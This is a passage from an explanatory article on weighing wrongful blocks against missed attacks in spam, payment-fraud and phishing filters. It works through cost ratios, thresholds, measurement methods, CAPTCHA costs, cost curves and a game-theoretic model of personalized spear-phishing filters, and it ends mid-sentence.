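The learned filter was clearly useful with λ at 1 or 9. With λ at 999, it failed on personal mail, where about three wrongful blocks among 618 legitimate messages outweighed the roughly 226 spam messages it caught. It passed on the mailing-list collection only when it used exactly 300 words as evidence and all the training data, and the researchers doubted that anyone could find such a setting in practice. They concluded that a filter of this kind was not safe enough to delete mail by itself and needed "additional safety nets", such as asking the sender to post the message again.

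With λ at 999, their test treated a single wrongful block as worse than missing all 481 spam messages, so a filter could pass only by blocking no legitimate messages. A few thousand messages are enough to show that a filter makes too many errors for this standard, but too few to show that one meets it. The third study also tried a filter that compares each new message with the most similar old ones. With λ at 999, this filter beat having no filter at several consecutive settings. Androutsopoulos and colleagues preferred it for that use, but warned that it needed careful configuration.

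### What mail providers report now

Large mail providers such as Gmail and Microsoft 365 now usually move suspected spam to a folder where the user can still find it, which is the kind of safeguard the Athens researchers wanted. Wrongly filtering a legitimate message this way does much less harm than deleting it would.

They don't publish enough to calculate a total cost ratio, which requires the amount of spam as well as both kinds of error. The 2015 limits that Somanchi gave for Gmail (0.05% of wanted mail in the spam folder, 0.1% spam in the inbox) come closest. If spam and wanted mail had arrived in equal numbers, Gmail's total cost ratio would have been at least about 2 with λ at 999, and more than 180 with λ at 9. On those assumptions, Gmail's filter would have been better than no filter even if it had deleted everything it blocked.

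More recent statements mostly leave out wrongful blocks. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) repeats the company's 99.9% claim but gives no figure for legitimate mail wrongly blocked. Microsoft (2026) reported that its Defender filter missed 59% fewer serious threats than the closest rival email gateway in the comparison, but it also gave no wrongful-block rate. An average rate can also hide days when a filter fails. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* (2026) reports that a fault in Gmail's filter on January 24, 2026 let promotional mail flood inboxes and put false security warnings on legitimate messages.

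Independent testers count both missed spam and wrongly blocked legitimate mail. For *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review June 2026*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) sent 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 legitimate ones and 53 newsletters through 11 filters. Eight filters caught about 99.9% of the spam or more and blocked nothing legitimate. But with only 1,177 legitimate messages, a filter could block none of them by chance even if its true wrongful-block rate were 0.2%, four times the limit Gmail reported in 2015. The same testing company, Virus Bulletin, also examined two add-on filters for Microsoft 365. *VB ESA* (2026) reports that Microsoft's own filter stopped every phishing sample before it reached the add-ons, but the test's score of zero wrongful blocks describes the add-ons, not Microsoft's filter.

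Răileanu and Luca rank filters by the percentage of spam caught minus five times the percentage of legitimate mail blocked. The test contained 83 spam messages for every legitimate one, so one wrongful block lowered a filter's score as much as about 410 missed spam messages. The effective λ was therefore about 410, not 5. The weakest filter, the free program Rspamd, caught 68% of the spam and blocked 3.3% of the legitimate mail. With λ at 410, its total cost ratio was about 2, but only because 99% of the test mail was spam. If a user received equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, the same error rates would give a ratio of 0.07, and the user would be far better off with no filter.

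### Why high-margin shops accept riskier orders

The rule gives a simple limit for an online shop. Suppose an order has a price P, of which the shop keeps a share m as profit if the buyer is honest. If the buyer is a thief, the real cardholder disputes the payment and the bank takes the money back, which is called a chargeback. The shop loses the goods, which cost it (1 − m)P, and pays a fee f. If the probability of fraud is q, the order is worth accepting when

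(1 − q)mP > q((1 − m)P + f), which simplifies to q < mP/(P + f).

For US sellers who use Stripe, f is at least $15. According to Walla's *What are Stripe chargeback dispute fees?*, Stripe has charged another $15 since June 2025 if the seller contests the chargeback. Redo's *Stripe chargeback fees, and the refundable one* adds that a seller who wins gets the second fee back but usually not the first. The table shows the limit for a $100 order with a $15 fee.

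| Profit margin | Gain if the buyer is honest | Loss if the buyer is a thief | Highest acceptable fraud probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $90 | $25 | 78% |
| 50% | $50 | $65 | 43% |
| 20% | $20 | $95 | 17% |
| 5% | $5 | $110 | 4.3% |

A software company with a 90% margin should accept an order even if it is probably fraudulent, because a stolen copy costs the company little and an honest sale is nearly all profit. An electronics shop with a 5% margin needs 22 honest sales to make up for one theft, so it should refuse an order with a 5% chance of being fraudulent. High-margin sellers can therefore tolerate more fraud without being careless.

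Even the electronics shop would accept nearly all its orders. If its fraud rate matches the 1 payment in 1,000 that Stripe reports, and its scores are calibrated, at most 2.3% of its orders can have a fraud probability above 4.3%. A larger share would push the average probability above 0.1%.

Stripe tells sellers that wrongful blocks are as costly as fraud. If a shop counts only the order itself, the two cost the same on a $100 order only at a margin of 57.5%, where the shop would gain $57.50 from a legitimate sale or lose $57.50 to fraud, and the limit would be 50%. At lower margins, a missed fraud costs more than a wrongful block on that order.

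The limit in this example rises with the price because the fee matters less on a large order. At a 90% margin, a $10 order is worth accepting only if its fraud probability is below 36%. In Elkan's example, the limit fell as payments grew because the fixed cost was the annoyance to an honest customer, which matters most when the payment is small. A shop can add such a cost to its formula. If wrongly refusing a buyer loses the shop future business worth a, the limit becomes (mP + a)/(P + a + f). For the electronics shop, setting a to $20 would raise the limit from 4.3% to 18.5%, so the result depends heavily on a quantity that is hard to measure.

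### Reading a cost ratio from a threshold

An outsider can also use the rule in reverse. If a company blocks inputs above a calibrated probability t and lets the rest through, it acts as if

λ = t/(1 − t).

Meta reportedly used a threshold of 0.95 for banning advertisers it suspected of scams, which would mean it treated one wrongful block as equal to 19 missed attacks. A threshold of 0.99 would raise that number to 99, so a small change near the top of the scale can mean a large change in priorities. The ratio covers only the losses that influence the company's choice, which may leave out losses to other people.

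The inference fails if the scores are not calibrated. The 99.9% threshold that Sahami and colleagues chose implies a λ of 999, but only 36 of the 39 messages their filter blocked were junk. Messages just above a threshold are normally less certain to be junk than the average blocked message, so the odds at their threshold were probably no better than 36 to 3, which implies a λ of at most about 12. The sample is tiny, but the difference is large enough that a published threshold is a poor guide to a company's priorities unless the company also publishes how often inputs with that score turn out to be malicious.

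A company may also have options besides blocking an input or letting it through. Suppose that a wrongful block and a missed attack each cost $1, and that an employee can check any input without error for 5 cents. The company should let inputs through if their probability of malice is below 5%, block them if it is above 95%, and have the employee check the rest. Because the upper threshold depends on the price of a check, an outsider who saw only that threshold would mistakenly infer that a wrongful block costs 19 times as much as a missed attack.

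Laws and contracts can also affect the threshold. A bank that must refuse payments to people under sanctions may block a payment even when the probability of a violation is low, to avoid a penalty, even if it would earn more by accepting such payments. Card networks can penalise a shop with too many chargebacks, so the shop may refuse orders that would be profitable on their own. An outsider could count the expected penalty as part of the cost of a missed attack, but if the legal requirement is absolute, the threshold doesn't show how the company weighs one error against the other.

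Some thresholds are set without weighing costs. Many classifiers in scikit-learn use 0.5 unless the developer changes it, so a company that keeps this default has not necessarily decided that its two errors are equally bad. A single threshold can also cover inputs with very different costs. The threshold of 0.03 that Probabl found by trial and error would imply that a missed fraud costs 32 times as much as a wrongful refusal. Under the tutorial's assumed costs, a missed fraud cost 10 times as much for a €100 payment and about 3 times as much for a €10 one.

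## How the costs are measured

To use the threshold rule, a company needs to know the cost of a wrongful block and the cost of a missed attack, and both are hard to measure. When a filter refuses an honest order, the company never learns that the buyer would have paid, so its records understate its wrongful blocks. It usually discovers missed attacks eventually, but the worst ones are so rare that it may have no past case on which to base an estimate.

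Guesses about the first cost, that of refusing an honest customer, vary widely. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) assumed that half of all wrongly flagged purchases would not go through on the same card, and that the bank would lose its 1.75% fee on each of these. Refusing an honest €100 payment then costs the bank about 88 cents on average, while missing a €100 fraud costs it €100, so the bank should refuse any €100 payment that is more than 0.9% likely to be fraudulent. Probabl's assumptions give a limit of about 9% for a payment of that size, and Elkan's give about 15%.

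### Wrongful blocks that leave no record

*Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta on payment fraud, compares blocked payments to people who don't answer a survey. The company knows how accepted payments turned out, but it can't assume the blocked ones would have turned out the same way, because it blocked them for looking different.

Companies tend to have better figures for fraud than for lost sales. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* (Nanduri, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes changes that Microsoft made to its payment checks between 2016 and 2018. The abstract reports a $75 million reduction in fraud and a 1.38% cut in the rate of incorrect rejections, but gives no separate dollar value for the cut in incorrect rejections.

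Counting all refusals doesn't measure how much honest trade fraud filters turn away. *Declined card transactions*, an analysis of online card payments in Britain and the European Economic Area, found that 10% of domestic payments and 18% of cross-border ones failed, worth a total of €60 billion a year. Those figures include technical faults and refusals for valid business reasons, so they give at best an upper limit on the honest trade lost.

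Checking flagged cases a second time can reveal some of the errors. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports on an app that flagged 12,474 payments as suspicious over three months and asked the buyers to verify their cards with a tool the researchers had built. Of these payments, 7,612 passed, and only 12 of those led to chargebacks. If the app had blocked every payment it flagged, about 61% of the blocks would apparently have been wrong. The true share could be a little lower, because some victims never report fraud, or much higher, because the app's operator did not disclose how many of the 4,862 payments that failed the check came from honest buyers.

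### Letting a random share through

The most direct way to count wrongful blocks is to let a small random share of suspects through and see what they do. The email provider in the earlier example blocks 10,980 messages a day, of which 9,990 are legitimate. If it delivered a random 1% of them, about 100 legitimate messages and 10 attacks would reach their recipients. From each day's sample, the provider could estimate what share of its blocks were wrong, to within about five percentage points. But the filter normally misses only 10 attacks a day, so the experiment would double the number that get through.

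The provider can reduce the harm from releasing blocked messages by releasing mildly suspicious ones more often than highly suspicious ones and weighting the results. If a message had a 1 in 1,000 chance of release and turns out to be legitimate, it counts as 1,000 legitimate messages blocked. This estimate of wrongly blocked messages is unbiased as long as every blocked message has some chance of release, although a few heavily weighted messages can make it imprecise. If the provider never releases its most suspicious messages, it can't use this method to estimate how many of them were legitimate.

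Attackers can also exploit the releases. If the company chooses at random on each attempt and releases 1%, a fraudster who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Choosing only once for each card or account prevents this, unless the fraudster has many of them.

Tocker adds that regulations or the nature of the product often rule out such releases, and that in finance the results arrive late because chargebacks take time. The results are also biased, because a company will count a fraudulent payment as honest if the victim never disputes it, and so overestimate how many honest payments it blocks.

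As a substitute, Tocker proposes a statistical estimate of the share of fraud among blocked payments. A model trained on accepted payments predicts how likely each payment is to be fraudulent. The company then matches each blocked payment with the ten accepted payments with the closest predictions, and uses the share of fraud among the matches as its estimate. Tocker tested this on the card payments that Probabl used, whose outcomes are all known. In 1,000 trials, each with a mock policy that "blocked" 100 payments, the estimate was off by 3.3 percentage points on average.

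The method works only if blocked payments resemble some accepted ones. When a company blocks every payment above a certain score, the most similar accepted payments all have lower scores and may be much safer. The margins of error can also be unreliable. In simulations where the model had the wrong mathematical form, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 76% of the time.

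### Quarantines, complaints and experiments

Mistakes by email filters are easier to check and reverse than mistakes by payment filters, because a quarantined message still exists, while a shop has no comparable way to recover a week of refused orders. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) describes an email filtering error that began on February 5, 2026. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), the notice that closed the incident a week later, attributes the error to an updated rule for spotting malicious links and confirms that the company had released the last of the quarantined messages.

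People who search a quarantine still overlook legitimate messages. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam studied all 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004. The recipient regularly searched the spam folder and reported the filter's mistakes, yet eight legitimate messages remained misfiled. Cormack and Lynam found them by running other filters over the same mail and having the recipient judge a message again whenever a filter disagreed with its existing label.

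Checking only the messages on which filters disagree takes much less work than checking messages at random. One of the best filters in the study put about 39,400 messages in the spam folder, only six of them legitimate. A random sample of 1,000 of those messages would have missed all six about 86% of the time. But checking disagreements misses any mistake that every filter makes.

Even a complete count of lost legitimate messages doesn't give their cost, which also depends, as Cormack and Lynam point out, on how likely the recipient is to retrieve each message and how valuable it is. Personal messages made up 51% of the legitimate mail, but four of the eleven sets of results included no lost personal messages. The losses in those four were mostly newsletters, mailing-list posts and automated messages such as receipts. Valuing each lost message as an average one would therefore probably overstate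 the harm.

Complaints and appeals cost little to collect, but they miss everyone who doesn't notice a block or doesn't object to it. A wrongly blocked shopper can buy elsewhere instead of complaining. AI companies have the same trouble counting over-refusals, because a chatbot user whose harmless question is refused can rephrase it. If one wrongly blocked customer in 20 complains, 50 complaints mean 1,000 wrongful blocks, but the company rarely knows what proportion complains. That proportion also changes when the company makes its appeal form easier to find, so complaints can rise while the filter improves. Attackers appeal too, and a reviewer who believes one will record a correct block as a mistake.

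A controlled experiment measures how customers respond without relying on them to complain. The company randomly assigns users to a strict or a lenient threshold and compares how much they later buy, post or log in. Large platforms such as Meta track activity as well as complaints. The effect is hard to detect because a change of threshold affects few users. If the strict setting wrongly blocks one more user in 1,000, and those extra users then spend half as much, average spending falls by only 0.05%. If the standard deviation of spending is twice the average, the company would need about 250 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

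Comparing only the users whose scores lie between the two thresholds makes the experiment far more practical, because both thresholds give the same result for everyone else. About 250 of these users in each group would be enough if all of them were legitimate, but some are attackers, and a drop in their spending may be a gain for the company. The experiment can also miss slow effects, such as customers losing trust in a site full of scams.

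### Purchases by a known honest buyer

Researchers can avoid the missing outcomes by making the purchases themselves. Ali, Groß and van Moorsel (2020), in *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, studied a system that lets a customer's bank check an online payment and then approve it, refuse it or ask for a passcode. They made 64 purchases from two British shops with four British cards, all belonging to one of the experimenters. Because every payment was genuine, any refusal was a wrongful block. They varied the price ($13 or $406), the country they bought from (Britain or Germany) and the data the browser sent about the computer (the real data or another machine's).

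The estimated chance of refusal was below 5% for a cheap purchase made in Britain with the real browser data. Making the same purchase from Germany raised it to between 50% and 60%. Either a higher price or unfamiliar browser data raised it to 40% or 50% in Britain and made refusal almost certain from Germany. Refusals were more common than requests for a passcode, although a passcode would have given the real cardholder a chance to complete the purchase.

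The experiment was small, so its percentages are uncertain. Buying from Germany multiplied the odds of refusal by about 30, but the 95% range runs from 5 to 293. With only one cardholder, the researchers could not tell how much banks adjust to a customer's history, and the repeated test purchases may have looked suspicious. The results alone don't provide an overall wrongful-block rate, because half of the purchases came from abroad and half were expensive. To estimate that rate, a bank would have to weight each combination of location and price by how often honest customers shop that way.

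### What a missed attack costs

For common attacks, such as payments with stolen cards, a company can add up its past losses, although the total may not include the business it loses when customers leave afterwards. According to the Mendoza College of Business at the University of Notre Dame, Vamsi Kanuri studied 422,953 customers of a major US bank over five years. Kanuri found that defrauded customers lost trust and closed their accounts if the bank couldn't tell them who was responsible. The cost of a missed fraud therefore depends partly on how well the bank investigates it.

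A filter that is too lenient can also cause a user to miss legitimate mail. The person whose mail Cormack and Lynam studied had begun using a filter after overlooking two important messages among bursts of spam. Counts of wrongly blocked messages do not include such losses.

Past average losses are of little use for estimating the cost of serious breaches. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a breach that would cost $10 million, so its expected loss is $200,000 a year. It has an 82% chance of going ten years without a breach, in which case its average loss over that time would be zero. If it has one breach in those ten years, its average loss would be $1 million a year, five times the expected loss.

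Pooling the records of many companies makes it easier to estimate how often breaches happen, but the average loss is still hard to estimate because a few breaches can cost far more than the rest. If 99 breaches in 100 cost $10,000 and the other costs $10 million, the average is about $110,000. A sample of 50 breaches has a 61% chance of including only small ones, in which case the estimated average would be $10,000.

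For phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malware, a company can build an estimate from parts. Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2015), in *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, use three factors for each employee:

expected loss = damage if the employee is fooled × chance that a delivered email fools the employee × rate of targeted attacks.

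Suppose that an attacker who fooled a certain accountant by email would do $1 million of damage, that the accountant falls for 20% of such emails, and that attackers send one every two years. The expected loss is $100,000 a year if every email gets through, or $10,000 a year if the filter misses one in ten.

A company can measure the second factor by sending its staff harmless phishing emails. Laszka and colleagues cite an experiment at Indiana University in which researchers sent students such emails, based on public information about their acquaintances. The students' chances of falling for one varied with their gender, subject and year of study. In a company's own tests, employees who expect to be tested may be more careful than usual, and a real attacker may write a more convincing email than the company would.

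Laszka and colleagues argue that any well-prepared organisation should already have estimates of the other two factors, the damage and the rate of attacks. These estimates are probably the weakest part of the calculation, because they concern the same rare events that make past averages unreliable. Errors also multiply, so if each of the three factors could be three times too high or too low, the result could be 27 times too high or too low.

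A company should multiply each employee's chance of being fooled by the resulting damage before averaging across employees. Laszka and colleagues cite a report that the departments with the most sensitive data, such as finance and human resources, were the worst at spotting fraudulent emails. Suppose a designer has a 5% chance of being fooled, which would cost the company $100,000, and an accountant has a 20% chance, which would cost it $1 million. Their average loss per delivered attack is $102,500. Multiplying their average chance by the average damage gives only $68,750.

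### Refunds for lost mail

Contracts sometimes set a price for wrongful blocks. Under its December 2025 terms, Microsoft (2025) promises business customers a partial or full refund of a month's fee if its email filter mistakes too much legitimate business mail for spam. Microsoft now offers an edition of its *Service Level Agreements (SLA) for Online Services* dated December 2026.

| Wrongful blocks as a share of all email processed | Refund |
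|---|---|
| More than 1 in 250,000 | 25% |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| More than 1 in 100 | 100% |

The refund per wrongly blocked message varies widely. A firm that pays $1,000 a month and receives a million messages would get back $250 for five wrongful blocks, or $50 each, but $1,000 for 10,001, or about 10 cents each.

The agreement also provides a refund if the filter catches less than 99% of spam for more than a quarter of the month, and a full refund if it falls short all month. If half of the firm's mail is spam, the smallest refund requires at least about 1,300 missed messages and the full refund about 5,000. Comparing the smallest refunds for each error suggests a λ of about 270, but comparing the full refunds suggests 0.5, so the terms imply no consistent cost ratio.

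The guarantee also doesn't count legitimate mail sent to the junk folder, which is the most common kind of wrongful block because Microsoft 365 normally puts suspected spam there. It excludes bulk mail, personal mail and mail that is mostly not in English, and it covers only lost messages that the customer reports. A refund can't exceed the month's fee, and Microsoft pays nothing for lost revenue. The terms therefore show how much Microsoft is willing to risk, which may be far less than its customers lose.

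### The time people spend on CAPTCHAs

Some defences take up honest users' time instead of shutting them out. A CAPTCHA is a small test that a website uses to tell people from bots, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) reports a 13-month study of Google's reCAPTCHA v2 on a page where people at the University of California, Irvine, opened accounts or recovered passwords. The 3,625 users did not know about the study. They took 1.85 seconds on average to tick a box and 10.4 seconds if they also got a picture test, for an overall average of 3.53 seconds. At $7.50 an hour, which the researchers used as the US minimum wage, the time a user spends on the average test is worth about 0.7 cents.

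Searles and colleagues estimated that people have spent 819 million hours, worth $6.1 billion, on all versions of reCAPTCHA. They assumed 100 million tests a day throughout, based on a figure from 2010. About 497 million of the hours were spent on an older version with distorted text, for which they used a historical average of 9.8 seconds per test instead of timing it themselves. The other 322 million hours, worth $2.4 billion, are based on times they measured.

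The researchers call these estimates lower bounds. Their users were mostly students, who are probably faster than average, and most were close to the university's servers. In an earlier study, paid online workers took 3.1 to 4.9 seconds for the box and 14 to 26 seconds for the pictures. The total could still be too high if Google served fewer than 100 million tests a day.

The estimate also leaves out people who give up. The students needed an account for their courses, so they had to finish the test, but a shopper can leave. If a shop loses $20 of profit on each buyer who leaves, one departure in every 2,700 tests is a loss equal to the value of the time spent on all 2,700. For a shop, the number of people who give up probably matters more than the time the test takes.

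### Choosing a filter without a cost ratio

Cormack and Lynam considered the costs of the two errors too hard to quantify, so they reported the two error rates separately. The table shows how four of the filters they tested, all free programs, performed on 9,038 legitimate and 40,048 spam messages. The last three columns give the total cost, calculated from their results for different values of λ and counted in missed spam messages. With no filter, the total cost would be about 40,000.

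| Filter | Wrongful blocks | Missed spam | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 9 | Cost if λ = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 0.07% | 1.51% | 610 | 660 | 6,600 |
| SpamProbe | 0.34% | 1.03% | 440 | 690 | 31,400 |
| Bogofilter | 0.08% | 6.63% | 2,660 | 2,720 | 9,600 |
| CRM114 | 3.26% | 0.99% | 690 | 3,050 | 295,000 |

A single error rate would have been misleading. The spam filter CRM114 misclassified 1.4% of all messages and the filter Bogofilter 5.4%, but CRM114 marked 295 legitimate messages as spam and Bogofilter only seven. The overall rate mostly reflects missed spam, because 82% of the mail was spam.

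A company that knows both error rates can often choose a filter without knowing λ exactly. SpamAssassin did at least as well as Bogofilter on both errors, so Bogofilter never has the lower cost, whatever the value of λ. SpamProbe has a lower cost than SpamAssassin only if λ is below about 8, so a company choosing between those two needs to decide only whether losing a real message is worse than receiving about eight spam messages. The comparison is less certain when λ is very high, because SpamAssassin lost only six legitimate messages and the 95% range for its wrongful-block rate runs from 0.02% to 0.14%. With λ at 999, its cost could be from about 2,400 to 13,200.

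Cost curves, which Chris Drummond and Robert Holte introduced in 2000, extend this comparison to every cost ratio and base rate. Let b be the base rate, w the wrongful-block rate and m the missed-attack rate. The horizontal axis shows

x = b / (b + λ(1 − b)),

which is the share of the greatest possible loss that would come from missed attacks. The vertical axis shows the expected cost as a fraction of that greatest loss:

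cost = xm + (1 − x)w.

A filter with a fixed threshold appears as a straight line from w on the left, where only wrongful blocks matter, to m on the right, where only missed attacks matter. The company draws a line for each threshold of each filter, and the lowest line at any x marks the cheapest choice there. It also draws a rising line for blocking nothing and a falling line for blocking everything. A filter is worth using only where its line lies below both.

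The lines for SpamAssassin and SpamProbe cross at an x of about 0.37. This corresponds to a λ of about 8 when 82% of mail is spam, or about 1.7 if spam fell to half of all mail. A user with a λ of 4 should therefore prefer SpamProbe in the first case and SpamAssassin in the second, even if neither filter's error rates change.

A cost curve still depends on measuring w accurately. If a company finds only half of its wrongful blocks, the left end of the line will be half as high as it should be, and the line will understate the filter's cost where wrongful blocks matter most.

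## Email filters when the attacker chooses whom to target

The threshold rule assumes that a company's filter settings don't affect the chance that a message is malicious. That is roughly true of spam sent to millions of addresses, but not of spear phishing, in which an attacker picks particular people and writes to them individually. If a company filters its accountant's mail more strictly, the attacker may write to an engineer instead.

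Spear phishing is rare but does a lot of harm. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the security company Barracuda that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is involved in 66% of data breaches. If both numbers are right, a spear-phishing email is at least 1,900 times as likely to lead to a breach as an ordinary phishing email. Attackers usually write to only a few people, because many similar emails would raise an alarm. Laszka and colleagues describe an attack on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which attackers took over one employee's account and used it to send a malicious PDF to 16 others. One recipient opened it, which infected a computer.

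### The filtering game

Laszka and colleagues (2015) treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds after seeing that choice. The company commits to a threshold for each employee. The attacker sees all the thresholds, then chooses up to A employees to email.

It is easier to do the mathematics with the missed-attack rate f that a threshold produces than with the threshold itself. The filter's trade-off curve gives a wrongful-block rate FP(f) for each f, and this rate falls as f rises. Three amounts describe each employee:

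- L is the expected damage if the attacker targets this employee and the filter stops none of the targeted emails. It already includes the employee's chance of being fooled.
- N is the expected damage from ordinary malicious mail, such as mass phishing, if the filter stops none of it.
- C is the loss if the filter blocks all of the employee's legitimate mail.

An attacker who targets an employee can expect to do damage of f × L, so the attacker picks the A employees for whom f × L is highest. The company's total loss is

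sum of fL over the targets + sum of (fN + FP(f)C) over all employees.

If the company knew who the targets would be, it could set each filter separately, minimising f(L + N) + FP(f)C for each target and fN + FP(f)C for everyone else. But these settings may lead the attacker to choose different targets.

The attacker in the model knows a lot and has a single aim, to do the company as much damage as possible. A real thief may care only about what they can sell, and so may ignore an employee whose files are vital to the company but worthless to anyone else.

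### Two employees and one target

Suppose a company employs an accountant with an L of 10 and an engineer with an L of 6, in thousands of dollars a year. For both, N is 1 and C is 10, and the attacker can target only one. Let FP(f) be (1 − f)², so a filter that misses half of all attacks blocks a quarter of legitimate mail. Real filters do much better, but this curve keeps the arithmetic simple. The best setting for one employee considered alone is then f = 1 − D/20, where D is N for someone the attacker ignores and L + N for a target.

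| Policy | f, accountant | f, engineer | Attacker's target | Targeted damage | Ordinary malicious mail | Lost legitimate mail | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore targeted attacks | 0.95 | 0.95 | Accountant | 9.50 | 1.90 | 0.05 | 11.45 |
| Best single setting | 0.70 | 0.70 | Accountant | 7.00 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 10.20 |
| Guard only the accountant | 0.45 | 0.95 | Engineer | 5.70 | 1.40 | 3.05 | 10.15 |
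| Best pair of settings | 0.54 | 0.90 | Either | 5.38 | 1.44 | 2.24 | 9.06 |

A company that guards only the accountant expects to lose 8.95 but actually loses 10.15. It assumes that the attacker will still write to the accountant and do damage of 4.5, but the engineer is now worth 5.7 to the attacker, who writes to the engineer instead. The company is hardly better off than with one filter setting for everybody, even though it has blocked 30% of the accountant's legitimate mail.

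Most of the improvement in the last row comes from relaxing the accountant's filter. With the engineer worth 5.7 to the attacker, the company can raise the accountant's f from 0.45 to 0.57 without making the accountant the more attractive target. That change alone cuts the total loss to 9.09. Then tightening both filters slightly, until each employee is worth 5.38, lowers it to 9.06.

A company that always prepares for the previous attack does worse. After an attack on the accountant, it tightens the accountant's filter, so the attacker turns to the engineer and the company loses 10.15. If it then tightens the engineer's filter (f = 0.65) and relaxes the accountant's (f = 0.95), the attacker returns to the accountant and the company loses 12.35, more than if it had ignored targeted attacks. The company can escape this cycle only by planning for the attacker's response.

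The assumption that the attacker can see the filter settings may seem unrealistic. If the attacker cannot see them and always writes to the accountant, the company does best by guarding only the accountant, with a loss of 8.95. With the pair of settings that is best against an attacker who can see them, the company loses 9.06 whomever the attacker picks. Compared with guarding only the accountant, choosing this pair adds 0.11 to the loss if the attacker cannot see the settings but reduces it by 1.09 if the attacker can, so the company accepts a small extra loss to protect against a larger one.

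### Why the best settings make targets equally attractive

Laszka and colleagues proved that the best settings follow the same pattern in a company of any size. There is some level K such that every employee falls into one of three groups:

- Some targets are worth more than K to the attacker even when the company sets their filters as if an attack on them were certain. They keep those settings.
- Some employees are worth less than K even with filters suited only to ordinary malicious mail. The attacker ignores them, and they keep those lenient settings.
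- For everyone else, the company chooses f so that f × L is exactly K.

To see all three groups, suppose the company also employs a sales director and an intern, and the attacker can target two people. The director has an L of 20 and a C of 40, because customers' emails are valuable. The intern has an L of 3, and the other amounts are as before. At the director's best setting as a target, 0.74, the director is worth 14.75 to the attacker, far more than anyone else. The intern is worth 2.85 at the lenient setting of 0.95. The attacker therefore writes to the director and to either the accountant or the engineer. The best setting is still 0.54 for the accountant and 0.90 for the engineer.

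The company makes employees in the middle group equally valuable to the attacker because a difference would be wasteful. If the accountant were worth less than the engineer, the company could deliver more of the accountant's legitimate mail without attracting an attack. If the accountant were worth more, the company would usually gain by tightening the accountant's filter, and it could then relax the engineer's. The filters still differ in strictness, blocking 21% of the accountant's legitimate mail and 1% of the engineer's.

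A company could find the best settings by trying every possible set of targets, but the number of sets grows very quickly. There are 4,495 ways to choose 3 targets from 31 employees and about 44 million ways to choose 10. Laszka and colleagues avoid this by fixing K first and then carrying out four steps:

1. For each employee, work out the loss if the attacker ignores them. Use the lenient setting, unless it would make the employee worth more than K, in which case use f = K/L.
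2. Work out the loss if the attacker targets them. Use the strict setting, unless it would make the employee worth less than K, in which case again use f = K/L.
3. Subtract the loss in step 1 from the loss in step 2 to get the cost of having that employee as a target.
4. Let the A employees with the lowest such costs be the targets, and give everyone the setting from the matching step.

With these settings, the attacker can do no better than to target the people picked in step 4, so the company in effect chooses who is attacked. It then only has to find the K with the lowest total loss. In the example with two employees, the loss is about 9.8 when K is 4 and about 9.6 when K is 7, and it reaches its minimum of 9.06 when K is 5.38.

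Real trade-off curves have small bumps that the proofs assume are absent, so the loss can have several low points as K varies. A computer can find the lowest by trying every value of K worth testing. There are at most as many of these values as the number of employees times the number of messages used to test the filter, or 46,500 for 31 employees and 1,500 messages.

The search is this simple partly because the total damage is the sum of the damage from each target. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) applies similar reasoning to detectors of tampering with traffic lights. An operator sets the sensitivity of the detector at each junction, and an attacker then chooses which junctions to disrupt. Traffic jams at different junctions interact, and the best settings are so hard to compute that the paper uses approximate methods.

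### The test with simulated employees

Laszka and colleagues tested the method on two public collections of email. One, from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), has 4,601 messages, each described by 57 features such as the frequency of certain words. The other comes from the energy company Enron. They used 12,000 of its messages for training and 1,500 for testing, with 500 features per message. They trained a naive Bayes filter on each collection and measured each filter's trade-off curve.

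The researchers simulated 31 employees, with L between 0.5 and 5.5. Each step up this scale had about half as many people as the step below, as in a company with many junior staff and few executives. For every employee, they set L and C at about ten times N, arguing that falling for a targeted attack (L) and losing real mail (C) are both much worse than receiving ordinary spam (N).

They compared their settings with two ways of choosing a single threshold for everyone. The first assumes that the attacker picks employees at random, and the second that the attacker picks those with the highest L. With a single threshold, f is the same for everyone, so an attacker who maximises f × L will pick the highest L. The second method therefore gives the best single threshold. In the example with two employees, it gives the loss of 10.20 in the table, while the first method gives an f of 0.75 and a loss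 of 10.25.

Personal thresholds led to lower losses on both collections, however many employees the attacker could target. If the attacker behaves as the model assumes, the method cannot do worse than a single threshold, because giving everyone the same threshold is one of the options it considers. Only the size of the improvement could therefore be informative, and that depends on damage figures that the researchers made up. The relative improvement was larger for Enron. The researchers suggest this may be because its messages had more features, but the two collections also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is not much evidence for that explanation.

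The experiment shows that a company could compute such settings from an ordinary filter's test results, but it doesn't estimate how much a real company would save.

### Attackers who keep trying

The attacker in the 2015 model picks all the targets at once and pays nothing for each email. In practice, some attackers target a few people for months and learn from each attempt. Zhao, An and Kiekintveld (2016), in *Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks*, model an attacker who wants one credential, such as a database password, that several employees may be able to provide.

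The attacker writes to one employee at a time, at a cost of c per email, and can tell whether each email arrived. If the filter stops it, the attacker can try again. If it arrives, the employee falls for it with probability a and then gives the attacker access with probability k. An employee who doesn't fall for it becomes alert and can't be fooled later. If the credential is worth V, an email to this employee is worth sending only when

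f × a × k × V > c.

If one email is worth sending, so is another after the filter blocks it, since nothing has changed. The attacker therefore keeps writing until an email gets through. As a result, the chance that the attacker ends up with the credential is

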